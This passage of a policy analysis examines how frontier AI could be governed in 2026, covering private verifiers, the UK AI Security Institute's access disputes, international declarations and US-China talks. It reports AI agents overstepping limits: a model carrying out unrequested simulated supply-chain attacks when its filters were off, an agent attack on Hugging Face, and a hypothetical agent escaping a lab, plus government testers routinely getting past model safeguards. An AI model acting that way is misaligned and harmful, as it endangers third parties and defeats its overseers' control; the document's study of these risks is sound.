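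The first two would probably be easiest for the companies to accept. The accord's signatories have already promised to do much of what the FRONTIER Act covers, and OpenAI supports the Great American AI Act, the draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* gives the most detailed account of how private checkers could work under a public authority. Its proposal would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety framework that met federal minimum standards. The regulator would review the minimum standards regularly and could not let the public's margin of safety fall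 below its level at the previous review.

The plan distinguishes checking whether a company follows its own framework (compliance) from checking whether that framework is good enough (adequacy). Auditors often confuse the two in voluntary audits. A company that promised to test one in every thousand agent runs, and did so, would pass a compliance check but might fail an adequacy check. Under the plan, private verifiers could eventually check compliance, but only the government could decide whether a framework was adequate.

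ARI would introduce the private verifiers in three phases. At first the government would do all the checking. Once there were enough good verifiers for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, the developer would choose one to work alongside the government. In the last phase, the developer and the government would each choose a private verifier to do the examination. Officials would still do some examinations themselves, so that they kept the skills to notice a bad one.

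Fees would go through a fund that the regulator controls, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. Passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits. The government could order a halt to dangerous work in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

This plan addresses many of the complaints about SAFA's design, but it requires a regulator that can hire experts and act independently. ARI would limit the danger of a bad law by ending the system after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years is a long time in AI, so the regular reviews of the standards would matter more than the end date.

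### Would a private body prepare the way for law or replace it?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI companies must be made to decide in the public's interest. His argument is strongest where a company would lose more from safety than it gains, because a private body can always relax a rule that hurts its members. The best reply is that government control doesn't guarantee decisions in the public's interest either. The Trump administration kept its framework for testing models secret and has opposed new AI laws, so in the short term the alternative to SAFA may be no common standard.

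Lina Khan fears that self-regulation delays laws in this way. She compares it with the oversight that Meta set up for itself from around 2018, which she thinks was meant more to hold off government scrutiny than to change the company. She writes that jury trials years later showed that Meta had concealed evidence that its products harmed young people. One company's history can't show that a law would otherwise have passed, but it suggests that lawmakers should ask for evidence that a voluntary system works before they treat it as a reason to wait.

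Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor who wants an independent standards board, thinks law usually follows what companies have already built. He says the EU's AI Act copied the industry's own system almost intact. California's SB 53 is a better example for frontier safety, since it requires large developers to publish the kind of framework they had invented themselves. Companies can also find out which procedures are practical before a legislature requires them of everyone. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019.

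But his examples can also support the critics. If law copies the industry's standards, the companies that wrote them choose much of the law. AI Central argues that turning the accord into legislation would favour its six signatories, which already have the necessary teams, over smaller developers that would have to create them. Accounting also shows that good standards aren't enough. American accounting firms used to review one another's work, but this didn't stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's misleading accounts. In 2002 Congress created a separate public board to inspect the auditors, which ARI uses as a model for supervising private verifiers.

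The Cato Institute prefers the accord's flexibility to a licensing system. Under the accord, companies can choose their auditors, update their methods and avoid waiting for a government permit. In an August commentary, the Cato Institute (2026) also warned that an AI version of FINRA would raise constitutional problems, because a private body could bar a company from selling a product worth billions of dollars.

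The accord's flexibility also causes the uncertainty Cato complains about, which is a problem for Cato's position. The signatories didn't define a "robust" control, so a company can't know in advance what officials will punish. A short statute could define the government's powers and give companies a right to appeal without prescribing every test. That would protect developers from arbitrary decisions better than a one-page agreement with the president.

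Some proposals combine the two approaches. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommends accepting the companies' proposal for a standards body and adding public enforcement. Gavoor (2026), in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, suggests that the government first use its purchasing to reinforce good self-regulation and that Congress later write the results into law.

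Gavoor adds that such a law could support overriding state rules that conflict or go too far. A private standard that led to federal legislation could therefore leave the public with less protection. If Congress adopted a weak SAFA standard and cancelled Illinois's compulsory audits, for example, developers there would have fewer duties than before. ARI would avoid this by letting a federal rule replace a state rule only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and is at least as protective.

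## Can other governments or international bodies stand in for Washington?

Other governments can test frontier models, help write standards and set conditions for selling AI in their own markets. They can't send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco, and much of what they can do works only while Washington allows it. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until American officials had reviewed them, but it had reportedly dropped the request by mid-October.

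### What a government can do from abroad

A government usually has the most power over foreign developers that want to sell in its country. It can also decide what its own agencies buy, regulate data centres on its territory, and investigate when a foreign company's agent breaks into a computer there, as happened in Australia.

Some governments also have expertise that private evaluators lack. Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a defence laboratory at Porton Down that studies chemical and biological weapons, so it has some of the relevant classified knowledge. British testers still need the developer to give them access before they can use that knowledge on a closed model.

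### How one market's rules spread

In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" to describe how companies that sell worldwide often follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere, because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several. Bradford argues that the effect requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who can't easily move elsewhere, and a product that the company can't cheaply vary by region.

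One government's rules can change products sold in other countries. The EU required new phones to have a USB-C port from the end of 2024. Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in September 2023, probably because a separate European model would have cost more than it was worth. Governments can also copy one another's laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has safety duties for models above a computing threshold, as the EU's AI Act does.

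With frontier models, the effect should be strongest for work that a developer does only once. Training is so expensive that no developer would train a separate model for Europe. If EU rules led a developer to remove dangerous biology papers from its training data, customers in Brazil would get the same safer model. A hypothetical €50 million set of tests would also cost the same whether the developer sold the model in one country or in fifty.

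A company can easily confine a delay to one market. In the earlier invented example, a company gained €1.5 billion by releasing a model two months early. If a European rule required two more months of work and the EU provided a fifth of the company's sales, delaying the release only there would cost about €0.3 billion, which is €1.2 billion less than delaying it everywhere. European rules are more likely to spread testing to other countries than to delay releases there.

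### Withheld models and internal use

Developers have already kept models out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release its next multimodal Llama models, which could process images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The dispute was mainly about privacy law. When the models came out that September, their licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.

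A developer can also offer different terms in different places. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored it with changes that included a form for Europeans who objected to the use of their data in training, and adding a form for one region costs much less than building a separate phone factory.

Keeping a dangerous model off the market protects a region's customers but may not protect anyone else there. A criminal in another country could use the model to attack a hospital in Berlin, while the hospital's own security staff couldn't use it to look for weaknesses. The threat of exclusion is still useful if the developer wants European revenue enough to fix the model.

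Market rules are also hard to apply to a model that isn't for sale. According to the AI Act's introductory text, the duties for general-purpose models don't apply when a model is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. If a developer used an unreleased model for six months to write code for its successor, its lawyers could argue that this was internal research, and the Commission could argue that it was essential to a future product. Either way, the Commission might not learn of the model until the six months were over.

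### Britain's public tester

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is the best example of a government body that tests foreign models by agreement. It has no legal power to demand a model. Its annual budget is about £66 million, according to *ΗΠΑ*, a report on the Greek news site Reporter.gr.

AISI has still had good access to models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

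UK government tests gave the public a warning about what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra might do if its safeguards failed. In 29.2% of simulated runs with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, tampering with software that other people then install. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The public release of Astra has safeguards that the tested version lacked, so its risk could be much lower.

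AISI also publishes broader findings and free software for running evaluations. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, although doing so was getting harder. Getting around one model's safeguards against biological misuse took about 10 minutes, while it took more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

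The limits of access by agreement became clear in September 2026, when AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The company said only American organisations had the model. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government test new models first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

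A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with its partners. There is a reasonable case for this. If Mythos can find unknown flaws in widely used software, a leak from a foreign tester could help attackers before anyone has fixed the flaws. But British hospitals may use the same software, and AISI can't help protect them from a model it hasn't seen. It is unclear how far the request explains Anthropic's decision, because Mint reports only that the company appears to have followed it.

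On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that month that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, so his statement doesn't show whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

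Parliament could make AISI testing a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. That would help with a developer that wanted British customers but found testing inconvenient. It would have done little in September, because Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers.

### The call for control

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (count from Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Finland's president and Norway's prime minister started the initiative. The other signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

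The statement makes three main requests, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before deployment as a mandatory step, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

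The last request would come closest to replacing Washington, but the statement doesn't create an institution or specify thresholds. The signatories also have little direct authority over the largest developers. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

President Trump had promised two days earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. Later that week he dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* reports that on the day of the statement his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the company's management was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, rather than a group of AI agents. Bessent's point about blame is fair, and it also supports having rules for managers.

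### The Paris declaration

Some of the missing governments joined a more detailed agreement on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine governments as signatories, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada. BetaKit's earlier report gave different numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list. The United States is not on it either, so the three companies' signatures show that some American developers will make promises to foreign governments without waiting for their own.

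The signatories agreed to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and build a public repository of evaluation methods. A standard format would make it easier to compare a British test with a Japanese one. Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control "including during training and internal use", the stages that market rules have the most trouble reaching.

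The most useful passage for SAFA may be the commitment to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A government could recognise a standard that SAFA had written, and two of SAFA's three founders have already signed a promise to follow such standards. Outside governments could also gain some influence by withholding recognition until SAFA gave independent members real votes.

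The declaration has no penalties, though, and some of its promises are weak. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate.

### Work at ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Their members are national standards bodies. The American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, represents the United States and runs the committee's secretariat, so this work can continue without the federal government. A draft international standard generally needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against it, so one country can't block it alone.

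SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which describes a management system for AI. To get a certificate, a company has to assign responsibilities, assess its risks, decide how to deal with them and review the results. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. Other SC 42 standards cover terminology, risk management, impact assessments and the organisations that audit AI management systems.

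These standards cover frontier risks only indirectly. A developer could include nerve agents in the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but the standard doesn't specify which chemistry test to use or what score should stop a release. Certification could therefore repeat the problem with Responsible Care, whose auditors mainly checked procedures.

ISO estimates that a standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication, which is far too slow for a test of hacking ability. ISO and IEC could still write the parts that change slowly, such as rules for documenting tests, protecting the questions and reporting uncertainty, while SAFA or government institutes updated the tests themselves.

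Basing rules on an international standard, such as one from ISO, would also help a government defend them against an American trade complaint. Under the WTO's treaty on technical barriers to trade, a technical regulation that follows a relevant international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. This defense would be weaker for models sold as a service, which the treaty doesn't cover.

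### The network of government institutes

The government institutes deal more directly with the risks. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, launched a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In a joint exercise in 2025, members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. They mainly wanted to improve their testing methods rather than rank the models. If one institute gives an agent ten attempts at a task and another gives it one, they could reach different conclusions about the same model. A frontier standard requires agreement on such details.

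The network can make its members' results comparable, but it can't force a developer to hand over or fix a model. Biological and nuclear risks are harder for it to address because its members can't freely share the secrets that the tests depend on. It would most likely contribute to a private regime by providing tests that SAFA's founders didn't write.

### Three rival forums

Governments that want to cooperate on AI have several places to do it, and the largest powers prefer different ones.

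| Forum | Leader | Main purpose | Possible use for frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica, launched December 2025 | United States | Secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing for friendly countries | Access to chips could become a reward for following a standard |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance, created August 2025 | United Nations | Discussion of non-military AI among all UN members | Shared principles, informed by a scientific panel |
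| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed July 2025 | China | Wider access to AI and coordination of rules, especially for developing countries | A way to involve Chinese developers |

Pax Silica has the most economic power behind it, but its purpose is to protect supply chains. A member can meet its terms without testing a model for dangerous abilities. Singapore and Australia belong to it and also signed the September call, so some governments see no conflict in joining both kinds of effort.

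The UN has the widest membership but the least power over companies. Its scientific panel is probably more useful for standards than the dialogue. On the day of the September call, the panel published a report on the Hugging Face attack. It recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, including limits on the tools agents can use, records of what they do, and a way to cut them off. Zaobao identifies Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, as a member of the panel. The General Assembly approved the panel's appointment in February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

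China's proposed organisation could attract the Chinese open-model developers that SAFA probably wouldn't. But American developers would be very unlikely to let a body based in Shanghai inspect their models, and Washington probably wouldn't permit it. If each forum wrote its own tests, developers might also choose the most lenient ones.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration rejects global regulation but has been willing to discuss AI risks with China. During Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

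In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If they did, American and Chinese developers might eventually use similar tests, which no other forum is close to achieving.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement concerns how armies use AI, so it wouldn't affect a commercial developer's decision to release a model.

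聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments planned another round of the dialogue for 27 November. No result was public by early December. The incident channel may be the most practical part of the plan, though it wouldn't prevent an AI agent from escaping. If one escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked an American power company, a quick warning could help the company and persuade Washington that Beijing hadn't ordered the attack.

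### What American opposition can cost

Other governments can still proceed with safety standards if the United States is absent, though they will have less money, expertise and influence. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris declaration in the absence of the United States. But if the United States opposes the standards, it can punish governments for proceeding and forbid companies to help them.

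Trade retaliation is the broadest threat. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies in response to EU rules for technology companies, and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target. Neither dispute was about frontier safety, but a government considering a fine for OpenAI would have to expect similar treatment. The cost could fall on exporters with no connection to AI, who would then lobby against the fine.

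Washington can also withhold information. If CAISI found that a model could help with a biological weapon and kept the result secret, AISI might spend months finding the same thing, or miss it. A developer could tell the British directly, unless Washington asked it not to. The request in September was apparently informal, but British officials took it seriously enough to negotiate over it.

The hardest problem arises when governments give a developer conflicting orders. Suppose the European Commission used its powers under the AI Act to demand access to a model, while the Commerce Department had sent the developer a letter barring foreign nationals from using it. The Commission could fine the developer for refusing, but disobeying the Commerce Department could send executives to prison, because wilfully violating American export controls carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

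European companies faced a similar choice in 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran. The EU updated a law to forbid them from complying with those sanctions. Many large companies, including Total and Maersk, left Iran or reduced their business there anyway, because they had more to lose in the United States. An American developer, whose staff and headquarters are under American law, would have even less reason to obey the EU.

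The Commission could avoid part of the conflict by appointing American experts to examine the model in the United States, since an order like the one in June applies only to foreign nationals. Those experts would still have to send their findings to Brussels, and Washington could try to restrict what they reported.
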